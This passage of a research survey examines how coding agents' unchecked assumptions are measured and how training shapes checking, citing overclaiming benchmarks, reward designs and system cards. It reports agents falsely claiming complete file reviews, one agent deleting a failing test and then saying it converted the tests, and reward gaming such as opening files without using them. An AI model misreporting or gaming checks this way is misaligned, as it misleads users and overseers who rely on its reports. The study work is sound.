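An agent rarely states its assumptions. The billing agent that trusts the name `get_balance` writes a guard that works only if the balance is current, without saying that it assumes this. To count such assumptions, researchers have to infer them from what the agent did, what it wrote about its work, or what it missed. They have tried all three, and every method they have used overlooks some assumptions or flags some harmless behaviour.

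### Comparing the final report with the record

Claims about the agent's own work are the easiest to test, because they can be checked against the trajectory. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built OverclaimBench to test such claims. They asked 12 agents to review sets of files and write a one-page brief. Three of the five scenarios involved code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The other two involved 240 mathematical proofs and 519 planning documents. Each agent attempted each scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code scenarios. This left 1,140 runs.

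A program then worked out which files each agent had touched. A file counted as touched if the agent's tool output included at least one line that appeared in no other file. If `payout.py` and `refund.py` both begin with `import logging`, that line doesn't count because it could have come from either file. But a single search result showing `def send_payout(batch):` is enough for `payout.py` to count, even if the agent never sees the other 300 lines. The rule is lenient because an agent may reasonably search a file instead of reading all of it.

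Even by this standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). A judge model compared the agent's report for each of these runs with the list of untouched files. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them, left the gap unmentioned in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues call the first two outcomes, which make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, misleading. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the incomplete runs, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

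The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. This difference can't be attributed to dishonesty, because agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%). Many of those admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. Detection depended most on whether the agent had seen the evidence. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen every line needed to identify them, and 1.8% when they had not. A false claim of completeness does harm after the review because it gives the user no reason to check the files again.

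The choice of denominator can change the conclusion. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six models to use subagents or prohibited it. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. The number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

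This method can detect an assumption only if it leads to a false statement about the work. If the billing agent reported its work honestly, the method would miss its belief about the balance. The lenient rule misses more. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines, but none of these runs could count as an overclaim. The 67.9% figure is also not an estimate for everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

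### How often agents oversell in ordinary use

The research organisation Transluce has examined about 8,600 real coding sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports how often agents "oversold" their success, meaning a user who read only the agent's messages would think the work more complete or better verified than the trajectory shows. A judge model found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and in 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the integration tests.

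*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* prints the full instructions given to its judge, which define a claim as overselling if the trajectory contradicts it or if the agent expresses certainty about something it never observed. For example, "All tests pass" is overselling if no test ran. An agent can avoid the label by naming the specific gap, as in "I did not run the tests". A case is severe only if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious.

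These rates are much lower than OverclaimBench's partly because they count only severe cases. In one worked example from the instructions, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent could not see it. The instructions class this as overselling, but not as severe. They also exclude honest mistakes from the severe category, so an agent that sincerely believed `get_balance` was current would not be counted. The 1.8% therefore indicates how often agents seriously misrepresent their work, but is a poor measure of how often they assume things.

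Zhang warns against comparing models, because each was used in a different, non-random set of sessions. The gap between 1.8% and 0.1% could likewise reflect different users, tasks or models.

### Requiring a source for every name and number

An agent's answer can also be compared with what its tools returned. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, present a language for writing rules about trajectories, such as "search before answering". One of their rules tests whether an answer is grounded:

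κ<sub>ground</sub> ≡ ∀*e* ∈ ent(*a*), *e* ∈ out(*τ*)

Here *a* is the final answer, and ent(*a*) is the set of identifiers, file paths and numbers in it. Similarly, out(*τ*) is the set of identifiers, file paths and numbers in the tool outputs of the trajectory *τ*. The rule holds if every item in ent(*a*) is also in out(*τ*). For example, an agent might list a folder that contains `accounts.py` and then answer that `get_balance` is on line 12 of `accounts.py`. The file name appeared in the tool output, but the function name and line number did not, so the answer fails the rule even if it is correct.

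Elkoussy and Perez asked three models 160 questions about where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects. The models could list folders and read files. The researchers used an ordinary prompt that didn't specify how to find the answer, and a strict prompt that required the model either to answer only from what it had retrieved or to refuse.

| Model | Prompt | Correct and grounded (%) | Correct but not grounded (%) | Incorrect but grounded (%) | Incorrect and not grounded (%) |
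|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Ordinary | 3.4 | 7.5 | 48.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Strict | 4.1 | 3.8 | 50.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Ordinary | 0.0 | 49.7 | 0.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Strict | 0.3 | 59.4 | 3.4 | 36.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Ordinary | 0.0 | 48.8 | 1.6 | 49.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Strict | 3.4 | 44.7 | 9.7 | 42.2 |

With the ordinary prompt, the two larger models got about half the answers right without fully grounding any of them. They were probably relying on memory, because the share of correct answers across the three models fell from 52.0% on the most popular projects to 24.0% on the least popular, although popular projects may also differ in size and complexity. A score based only on correctness would give full credit to these correct but unchecked answers.

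The strict prompt raised the share of grounded answers, but for the larger models most of the gain came from refusals. A refusal counts as grounded because it names nothing that could break the rule. An agent could get a perfect grounding score by refusing every question, so the score means little without the share of questions the agent answered.

The rule also accepts claims that the tool output doesn't support. For example, the claim "`get_balance` in `accounts.py` returns the current balance" passes after a single search that prints both names. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, separate evidence that supports a conclusion from output that merely influenced it. None of the benchmarks they catalogue covers the whole chain from a source to the final claim. The rule can also be too strict, because an agent may correctly add two balances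 it has read and report a total that appears in no tool output.

Elkoussy and Perez compared the rule with a judge model that checked whether each trajectory supported every claim in the answer. The judge accepted 6.4% of answers and the rule accepted 20.9%. The two agreed on 77.6% of answers, only slightly more than the 75% or so expected by chance. Two independent raters with those acceptance rates would both accept 1.3% of answers (0.064 × 0.209) and both reject 74.0% (0.936 × 0.791).

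AgentLTL can also score an agent from 0 to 1 on a set of weighted rules. The score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. If three rules have weights of 3, 2 and 1, an agent that breaks only the second scores 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. Elkoussy and Perez used this score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on artificial tasks with arithmetic tools. On 39 tasks with procedures that were not in its training, its accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and its average rule score from 0.628 to 0.803. On the full benchmark of 360 tasks, accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1.

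The rule score made up half of the reward. A quarter depended on getting the right answer and a quarter on similarity to a model trajectory, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding the procedure. The training rules covered which tools to call, in what order and with what arguments, but not grounding.

### Labelling the last check before the agent stops

In the FeatureArc experiments, agents extended one feature over several stages. Wang and colleagues had three models independently label the strongest check the agent ran in each stage: relevant tests, unrelated tests, a manual trial of the behaviour, a build of the program, or nothing. The models also labelled whether the checks covered all of the acceptance criteria, some of them, only implementation details, or no behaviour. The majority decided each label. One of the researchers labelled 180 stages without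 seeing the models' answers, and agreed with them on the strongest check in 97.2% of stages and on the coverage in 89.4%.

The last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% across all stages. Coverage was somewhat more informative. Stages whose checks covered every criterion passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% for stages whose checks covered only some.

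In one situation, the labels identify a specific unverified assumption. Agents ended 367 stages with their last test run failing. In 321 of these, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or already existed. It could have checked by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but agents did this in only 23 cases. Some of the unchecked explanations may have been right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test still passed the hidden tests. This count is less ambiguous than most because the agent states its assumption and there is an obvious way to test it.

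Most beliefs are harder to match with a check. The test `test_refuses_overdraft` would get the strongest label because it is relevant and exercises what the developer asked for, but it provides no evidence about the cache. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's checks covered every criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 46 of them, the first expectation the code failed to meet was in the written specifications or followed from them. In the other 14, it followed from the existing project, so the label for full coverage includes cases where the agent failed to learn what the existing code required.

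### Flagging passes reached by a poor process

Hidden tests can also miss an unverified assumption, if the edit passes anyway. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified. They kept the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs. For each task, they merged several passing runs into a map of known solutions, in which equivalent actions share a path and different approaches form branches. They then scored every run against a map built from other runs. A run scored well if it covered much of the map, included the same kinds of steps, and moved from exploring to editing to verifying without much backtracking.

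Of the 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) were "lucky passes", meaning they scored below 47 out of 100. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

| Kind of lucky pass | Runs | Runs with no verification | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 19 | Made a fix within eight steps and stopped |
| Brute force | 42 | 17 | Tried repeatedly until something worked |
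| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 18 | Made a partial fix that the tests accepted |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 1 | Searched at length without focus |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | 2 | Used a sound approach that was not on the map |

The last row contains false alarms. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it, and tested the fix, but scored poorly because its route overlapped little with the map. Leaving out such runs lowers the overall rate to 9.4%.

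Another 16 lucky passes came from a single task in the Requests library. According to Sahoo and colleagues, at least two of the passing runs on that task never edited the library's source code. An agent could hardly fix a bug that way, so either the unfixed code passed the hidden tests or the record is missing an edit. In both cases, "lucky" is the wrong description.

The bigger problem for measuring unverified assumptions about existing code is that AgentLens mainly shows whether agents verified their own changes. It counts reading a file before the first edit as exploration, and running tests or rereading an edited file as verification. An agent that opened `get_balance`, noticed the cache, made a correct two-line edit and stopped would therefore have no recorded verification, even though it had checked the belief that mattered most, while an agent that guessed what the function did from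 its name and then ran `test_refuses_overdraft` would have some.

### Planting a false cue

Researchers can plant a false cue, so that they know which belief they are testing, and see whether the agent's work depends on it. The renaming tests did this with names, and the stale-instruction study did it with outdated lines.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on the billing service by preparing two versions of the project that differ only in the body of `get_balance`. One body has the cache and the other always reads the ledger, but the name and docstring are the same. They would give an agent the same request 20 times on each version. An agent that never sees the body cannot tell the versions apart, so it should use `get_balance` in its guard about equally often in both. Suppose the agent being tested uses it in 14 of 20 runs on the version without the cache, but in only 4 of 20 on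 the version with it. The difference suggests that the body changed the edit in about half of the runs. If both counts were 14, there would be no sign that the agent took the body into account.

A planted cue also needs testing before the experiment starts. Otherwise, an agent might seem to have missed something that nobody could have found. Smyth and colleagues tested their planted defects by showing a model only the relevant files and confirming that it reported the defect. They then repaired the defect and confirmed that the model no longer reported it. When the evidence was spread over several files, they removed some of them to check that each was necessary.

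The result depends on how tempting the cue is, and it applies only to that cue. Because the researchers made the cue false, the experiment can't show how often names and comments are false in real projects. Explaining the outcome still requires the trajectory, because an agent that follows a false cue may have read the code that contradicts it, as Claude Code often did when it followed an outdated convention. An agent might also avoid the mistake by chance, for example by calling `ledger.read_balance` because the neighbouring code does.

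### Counting the beliefs behind one edit

Suppose the billing agent makes the faulty edit, runs `test_refuses_overdraft` as its last check, and accurately reports what it did. The test is relevant and passes, and the names in the report appeared in tool output. A planted-cue experiment could expose the agent's false belief, but only if the researchers already suspected `get_balance`. A more complete measure would start from the edit and list every belief about the existing code that the edit depends on. The table does this for an invented run.

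| Belief about the existing code | How the agent checked it | True? |
|---|---|---|
| `get_balance` accepts an account | Called it on a test account | Yes |
| It returns an amount in dollars | Saw 100 for an account holding 100 dollars | Yes |
| `charge` takes the money from the account | Read the body of `charge` | Yes |
| No money has moved before the line where the guard goes | Read the body of `charge` | Yes |
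| Callers of `charge` can handle a refusal | Read each caller | Yes |
| `get_balance` returns the balance at that moment | Did not check | No |
| No other function takes money from accounts | Did not check | Yes |
| The amount of a charge is never negative | Did not check | Yes |

The agent checked five of the eight beliefs. Its unverified share is 3/8, or 37.5%. One of the three unchecked beliefs is false, so its false-assumption rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. The two figures are connected by the share of unchecked beliefs that turn out to be false, which here is 1/3:

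3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8

The unverified share describes the agent's habits, but the share of unchecked beliefs that are false depends heavily on the project, because guessing what code does from its name is safer where programmers name things carefully. If the agent kept the same habits but moved to a project with worse names, and the share of its unchecked beliefs that are false doubled from 1/3 to 2/3, its false-assumption rate would double from 1/8 to 2/8.

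Each figure can mislead on its own. An agent that leaves six of the eight beliefs unchecked has a false-assumption rate of zero if all six are true. By that measure, it looks safer than an agent that leaves only one unchecked and happens to be wrong about it, but it would probably do worse over many edits. An agent can also lower its unverified share by checking trivial beliefs, such as what `max` returns, while skipping the one that could cost customers money.

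People may disagree about how to divide the list. Treating "accepts an account" and "returns dollars" as a single belief, for example, would change the unverified share to 3/7. People who have seen the agent fail are also likely to remember the belief that caused the failure and overlook the harmless ones. Researchers can reduce both problems by having several people write the list before anyone sees a trajectory, much as Smyth and colleagues recorded their planted defects in advance. ECLoop, the execution layer that Xu, Li and colleagues designed to counter premature commitment, likewise depends on explicit conditions about evidence. None of the studies described here has made such a list for ordinary edits, so there is no general estimate of either figure.

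### Reading a line and understanding it

The count also doesn't capture errors the agent makes when it misreads code it has checked. If the agent had opened `get_balance` but overlooked the cache, its unverified share would fall to 2/8 and its false-assumption rate to zero, but it would still make the same faulty edit. A full account needs a third figure, the share of beliefs that the agent checked but still got wrong, which would be 1/8 here.

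That figure is probably not negligible. In OverclaimBench, agents failed to report 16.8% of the planted defects for which they had seen every necessary line. Some may have noticed a defect and then lost track of it while writing the brief. But Smyth and colleagues also gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, and in some runs the model approved it. In its reports from those runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if the file had contained the standard argument, and said that every step came with a justification, though the faulty step had none. Smyth and colleagues' interpretation is that the model recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it instead of checking the one in the file. Most of the programmers who saw a total start at minus 99999 made a similar mistake.

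What the agent does next is better evidence of understanding. If it writes a test that makes two charges within 60 seconds, or calls the ledger directly and explains why, it has almost certainly understood what the cache does. Researchers could also ask the agent what `get_balance` would return 20 seconds after a charge. But the question draws attention to timing, so a correct answer might show only that the agent can understand the function when prompted, not that it understood the function when it wrote the edit.

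## Which training choices reward checking?

Developers shape how a coding agent works largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For software tasks, the score is usually an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, such as whether hidden tests pass. An agent can learn to check its assumptions about code this way only if checking raises its score.

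### What an outcome reward teaches

One common training method compares several runs of the same task. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds on a version in which a run's score is its reward minus the average reward of the other runs, and every step in the run gets that score. Suppose seven of eight runs pass the tests and earn 1, while the eighth fails and earns 0. Each passing run scores 1 − 6/7, or about 0.14, and the failing run scores −1. One passing run may have opened `get_balance` while another guessed correctly from its name what it does, but every step in both runs scores 0.14. If all eight runs pass, they all score 0, and the model learns nothing from the differences between them.

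Checking can still become more common, because over many tasks the runs that check should pass more often. Suppose that runs that check pass 98% of the time and runs that don't pass 90% of the time. Checking then raises the average reward by 0.08. But suppose the developer also penalises long runs to save computing power, and the extra tool calls for checking reduce the reward by 0.10. The average reward is then 0.88 with checking and 0.90 without it, so training will favour skipping the check, even though runs that check fail only a fifth as often.

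Developers do use length penalties. *CWM* (2025) describes how Meta trained Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model. On mathematics and competitive programming tasks, Meta reduced the reward for correct answers that exceeded a length limit, which it raised from about 8,000 tokens to 64,000 during training. Meta wanted to prevent wasted text and did not test whether the penalty affected checking. For tasks in existing software projects, Meta instead favoured longer runs when it selected the model's own successful runs as examples to imitate, along with other features such as an absence of tool errors.

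Training doesn't reward checking if the tests pass even when the agent's belief is false. If the hidden tests for the billing service only attempt charges on new accounts, the faulty guard passes as often as the correct one. An agent that opens `get_balance` gets no extra reward, and loses 0.10 if there is a length penalty. More training on the same tests would only strengthen the habit of skipping the check.

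Meta saw outcome rewards reinforce useless behaviour. Some runs contained gibberish but still passed, and the gibberish could then increase as training continued. Meta fixed this by discarding runs that contained rare tokens to which the model had assigned very low probability. Outcome rewards can also reinforce a lucky guess about a function, which is harder to filter out because it looks like ordinary work.

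### Guessing on an exam

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI researchers Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. They compare models to students taking an exam. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a student should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, including SWE-bench, grade this way.

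The comparison holds for an agent that remains uncertain. If it can't tell whether `get_balance` is current, a guess might pass, while stopping to say so earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues point out that giving a model a search tool doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search doesn't produce a confident answer.

Unlike a student in an exam, an agent can often look up the answer. It can open the file instead of guessing, and an outcome reward favours this if it makes passing more likely. On an exam, "I don't know" also takes the place of an answer, whereas an agent can submit its best patch and still report that it didn't check `get_balance`. Hidden tests don't evaluate the report, so admitting the gap doesn't change the reward.

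Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model with a probability *p* of being right should then expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target *t* of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. In the invented case, runs that don't check would average 0.90 − 0.10 × 9 = 0, and runs that check would average 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.80. After the length penalty, runs that check would still average 0.70 more.

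Kalai and colleagues made the proposal for benchmarks and did not train a coding agent with it. It also can't help when code based on a false belief passes the tests, because the grader then has no wrong answer to penalise.

### Training on execution traces

Another approach is to make the model better at working out what code does. An execution trace records each line as it runs, along with the values of the variables at that point. If the billing service calls `get_balance` 20 seconds after an 80-dollar charge, a simplified trace would look like this:

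| Line that runs | Effect on local values |
|---|---|
| `entry = cache.get(account.id)` | `entry` holds 100 dollars, saved 20 seconds ago |
| `if entry and time.time() - entry.saved_at < 60:` | None |
| `return entry.amount` | The function returns 100 |

Meta trained Code World Model to predict such traces, drawing on more than 120 million Python functions. It also trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data to see what each kind contributed:

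| Training data | Correct output predictions on CRUXEval (%) | Tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Including records of changes to GitHub projects | 44.6 | 18.6 |
| The same, plus execution traces | 73.9 | 18.4 |
| The same, plus traces and agent trajectories | 74.5 | 22.1 |

The traces greatly improved the models' ability to predict what code returns, but they made no difference to how many bugs the models fixed. A model that can trace a function when asked won't necessarily do so during a task. However, Meta ran this comparison before reinforcement learning, and a model might learn to use the skill later.

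Trace training also has gaps. Meta's traces leave out global variables and effects outside the program, so they would show the old value in `entry` but not the ledger falling to 20 dollars. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) found that Code World Model was reliable with numbers and lists but poor with text. The model correctly predicted the result of two text operations in a row 75% of the time, but with five operations it was right only 25% of the time. Traces of long-running programs could also be too long to fit in the model's response.

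Later work trains models on examples and also rewards them for correct predictions. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) rewards a model for correctly predicting the values at each step of a program. Models that only imitated example traces did worst, those trained only with the step rewards did much better, and those trained with both did best. These results concern predicting what programs do, not editing them.

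A model can earn such rewards without tracing if the training programs have accurate names. Including programs with misleading names should make this harder. A model that predicts runs well may also come to rely on its predictions when it could run the code. In Rahmani's example, the model reported finding text in a string that did not contain it. A real run would have returned −1, meaning "not found".

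### Rewards for investigating

A process reward depends on the steps an agent takes, so it can reward a useful investigation even if the final patch fails. In Cui and colleagues' design, an agent earns some credit when the name of a relevant file appears in its search results, and more when it opens the file. It also earns credit when an edit makes a failing hidden test pass, and loses credit when an edit breaks a test that used to pass. To measure the effect of each edit, the training software repeats it in a separate copy of the project and runs the hidden tests there.

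Suppose the billing task has two relevant files, `charges.py` and `accounts.py`. With Cui and colleagues' settings, the agent earns 0.005 when a search result lists `accounts.py`, another 0.02 for opening the file, and 0.10 for fixing one of two failing tests. These amounts are added to the outcome score, which can range from −1 to 1.

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Verified (% solved) | SWE-Bench Pro (% solved) | Average turns on Verified |
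|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 53.6 | 30.8 | 79.6 |
| Outcome only, with a standard method (GRPO) | 58.2 | 33.9 | 113.5 |
| Outcome plus rules about tool calls (G-RA) | 57.9 | 34.1 | 107.4 |
| Cui and colleagues' method without either kind of credit | 59.4 | 34.7 | 115.5 |
| Their method with credit for tests only | 62.0 | 38.0 | 87.3 |
| Their method with credit for files only | 60.7 | 35.8 | 96.4 |
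| Their full method | 63.8 | 39.3 | 81.8 |

Adding credit for finding files and credit for tests raised the share of tasks solved by 4.4 to 4.6 percentage points. Credit for finding files contributed less than credit for tests, since removing it lowered the share by only 1.3 to 1.8 points. The agents also needed far fewer turns, so better investigation need not require longer runs. Rewarding valid and preferred tool calls, as G-RA does, barely changed the results.

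Cui and colleagues measured whether agents succeeded, not whether they checked their beliefs. Their list of relevant files can come from the developers' own fix, and such a list would leave out a file that an agent needs to read but not change. The correct fix for the billing service changes only `charges.py`. If `get_balance` is in `accounts.py`, an agent might get no reward for opening that file.

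Agents can game these rewards by opening files without using what is in them. Cui and colleagues prevent some gaming by giving no extra credit for opening a file twice and by letting an agent that breaks and then repairs a test regain only what it lost. But the first opening counts even if the agent overlooks the cache, and opening an irrelevant file carries no direct penalty. File credit totals at most 0.05 per run, which limits the incentive to game it but is also too little to offset the hypothetical length penalty of 0.10.

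*A^2Agent* (2026) uses a similar reward for agents that only locate code, giving credit each time they find a relevant location. *CodeScout* (2026) instead rewards the final list of locations, and lowers the score for wrong entries so that agents can't score well by naming every file. In early experiments with the larger CodeScout model, agents often used all their turns without answering, and rewards fell almost to zero. The researchers then added a bonus for finishing in exactly the maximum number of turns. This encouraged agents to answer in time, but it also encouraged an agent that found the code on its second turn to keep going until the last.

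Hand-written rules about good practice are even easier to satisfy without understanding anything. Oderinwale designed a score that adds 0.10 for searching or reading at least twice before the first edit and 0.25 for running a test within five steps of an edit, and subtracts 0.15 for five edits in a row. Agentless, a scaffold that takes a model through a fixed routine, had the highest average score (0.600) and solved 40.7% of its tasks with Claude 3.5. An agent running Claude 4 solved 59.0% but scored only 0.345. It got no credit for testing, perhaps because it ran its tests through the shell and the scoring software didn't recognise them.

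Oderinwale did not train a model with this score and describes the points as relatively arbitrary. An agent trained with it could earn the 0.25 by writing a test that asserts nothing. More detailed rules, like those Elkoussy and Perez used in training, may work better.

Developers can also encourage checking through the examples that a model imitates. In *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a second model rewrites some of an agent's steps so that they lead to useful evidence. The rewritten reasoning may include only claims based on what the agent has already seen, and may not mention a file or function that has not yet appeared. The examples therefore show an agent checking before it makes claims. However, the second model has information about which evidence to aim for, and it is instructed to present the change as "a natural next thought". A model that imitates these examples might learn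 to write "let me first check" without learning to recognise what needs checking.

### Judges that read the trajectory

A developer could instead train a second model to judge the agent's work. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) trains one to predict the value of individual steps, and uses its scores to steer the agent towards better steps during a task. *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) trains a model to read a whole trajectory, explain what went right or wrong, and decide whether the agent solved the task.

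Hu and Chong first had GPT-5.5 compare successful and failed runs of the same tasks, then trained their judge on 10,390 trajectories with the resulting explanations. Next, they used reinforcement learning on a much larger set, rewarding the judge when its verdict matched the hidden tests. On 43,445 trajectories from other tasks, the judge's accuracy rose from 57% before training to 66% after the first stage and 78% after the second.

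The baseline for those figures is about 66%, because that share of the test trajectories had passed and a judge that approved everything would have been right that often. The first stage made the judge much better at spotting failures, since the original model had recognised almost none. But the final judge still approved 36% of the failed runs. On trajectories from R2E-Gym, one of the three sources, it was right 62% of the time, less than the 68% it would have scored by approving everything.

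Hu and Chong suggest using the judge as a training reward but have not yet tried it. Its mistakes would weaken the incentive to check. It approved 85% of successful runs and 36% of failed ones, so a success would receive on average only 0.49 more reward than a failure. If the judge's error rates were the same for runs with and without checks, the advantage of checking in the invented case would shrink from 0.08 to about 0.04.

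Training an agent against the judge could make this worse, because the agent would learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, which might include confident explanations or a display of tests. The judge was also trained on labels from hidden tests. If a lucky guess passed, it was labeled a success, so the labels didn't directly train the judge to penalize the missing check.

Some evidence suggests that judges can help in training. Cui and colleagues also tried SWE-TRACE, a method that scores each run against a list of criteria for the task and combines this score with the test result. A model trained this way solved 60.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% for one trained with the standard outcome reward. As with the process rewards, the improvement in results doesn't show that the model checked more.

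### Harder and hidden tests

Developers can keep the outcome reward and improve the tests. Suppose the hidden tests for the billing service include a second charge within a minute, which lowers the pass rate of runs that don't check from 90% to 70%. If runs that check still pass 98% of the time, their advantage grows to 0.28, which exceeds the length penalty. The agent learns to check without anyone having to define a good investigation.

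Later tasks can provide such tests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) grades a series of changes to the same project, and most of its graders test earlier behaviour again at each step. An agent that misunderstood `get_balance` in one step could then lose the reward for a later one. When the task is to make code faster, the agent earns a reward only if the code's results are correct and the speedup exceeds that of a reference solution. But the correctness tests have to cover the right cases. Adding a cache is an easy way to speed up a balance function, and a cache that returned outdated balances would pass if no test changed the balance between calls.

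An agent may learn little from very hard tasks if it never passes the hidden tests. *CWM* reports two ways to address this. For tasks the model had never solved, Meta at first included the hidden test in the prompt, which raised the success rate on them from zero to about 30%, and removed these hints later in training. Meta also gave failed patches a reward of 0 instead of −1 if they were similar enough to the developers' fix, and early experiments suggested that this change helped. Both measures create shortcuts, because an agent can write code just to pass a test it has seen, or produce a patch that resembles the expected fix but doesn't work.

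Harder tests also reward checking only when it concerns behavior the tests cover. If the agent writes the tests, they can repeat a mistaken belief in its code and so fail to expose it. Meta prompted agents to explore the code thoroughly and write comprehensive tests, but the reward did not depend on whether they did.

### What system cards report

AI companies publish system cards that describe how they tested a new model. Some of the tests measure whether a model reports unfinished work honestly. In one, models had to summarise a coding session with failed tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to figures from Anthropic's Fable 5 system card reported by Digital Applied (2026).

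That is a large improvement, but Fable 5 still often made false claims about its own work in another test. Smyth and colleagues found that in OverclaimBench, it falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs, compared with 36 for Claude Opus 5 and 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks were quite different, since the model in Anthropic's test answers questions about a session in which the failures can be found, while an agent in OverclaimBench has to keep track of what it has and hasn't read.

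Other cards describe similar problems. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic says that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. Honesty also doesn't always improve from one model to the next. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes it as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often follows some instructions to assert things it knows to be false.

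These reports don't establish which training choices caused the changes. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi noticed that Opus 4.8 had become more honest in agentic work but somewhat worse at handling adversarial situations, such as hidden commands in a web page. He suggests that Anthropic probably removed some training on those situations because that training encouraged dishonesty. He is guessing from two changes that appeared together, and Anthropic may have changed many other things between models.

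### Does training favour apparent success?

According to Smyth and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued more broadly in 2026 that agents oversell incomplete work because they optimise for "apparent success" instead of actual success or honesty. If a grader can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, both earn the same reward, and the second usually takes less effort.

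This could discourage checking as well as honest reporting. If a judge gives lower scores to reports that mention problems, an agent that opens `get_balance` and finds the cache must either fix its edit or admit the flaw and score lower. Not opening the function is safer, because the agent can then sincerely report success. None of these studies has tested whether agents learn to avoid checking for this reason.

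The argument depends on whether the grader sees the final report. Hidden tests don't evaluate the report, so a reward based only on them gives an agent no direct reason to oversell its work. A person or model that scores the report could provide one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that training on human feedback optimises for what people reward, and that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A developer who hopes the work is finished may likewise score a report higher if it says so.

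Smyth and colleagues' results fit Greenblatt's argument. So does research they cite, which suggests that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward. But OverclaimBench tested finished models that had already been through many kinds of training. An agent may also claim to have read every file because it lost track during a long session, or because the reports it learned from usually describe completed work. The benchmark measures how often agents make false claims, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

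## Which tools and forms of oversight make agents check?

Most teams that use a coding agent have no say in its training, but they can tell it to check its work, interrupt it before it edits, or block an edit until it has looked at certain code. They can also review what it submits. Written instructions seem to increase the amount of checking more than its quality. Blocking edits has given better results, though the main evidence comes from two models and one benchmark. People who review the finished code often miss mistakes.

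### Telling the agent to check

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026), Dan Luu examined whether a short instruction makes an agent test its work better. Luu had Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, implement the Zstd data compression format in Rust. The agents worked from the format's specification, without access to the internet or the tests.

Luu tested 26 versions of the prompt. One contained only the task, and the others added an instruction such as "Use test-driven development" or the name of a tool. In four more conditions, the agent had a "skill", a file of reusable instructions that it could open when it seemed relevant. Luu ran each condition 80 times at each of two effort levels and counted the runs that passed every hidden test.

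No condition scored much better than the rest, and the prompt with no added instruction scored well above average. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher, which Luu attributes to chance. Test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a failing test before the code that makes it pass, scored below average.

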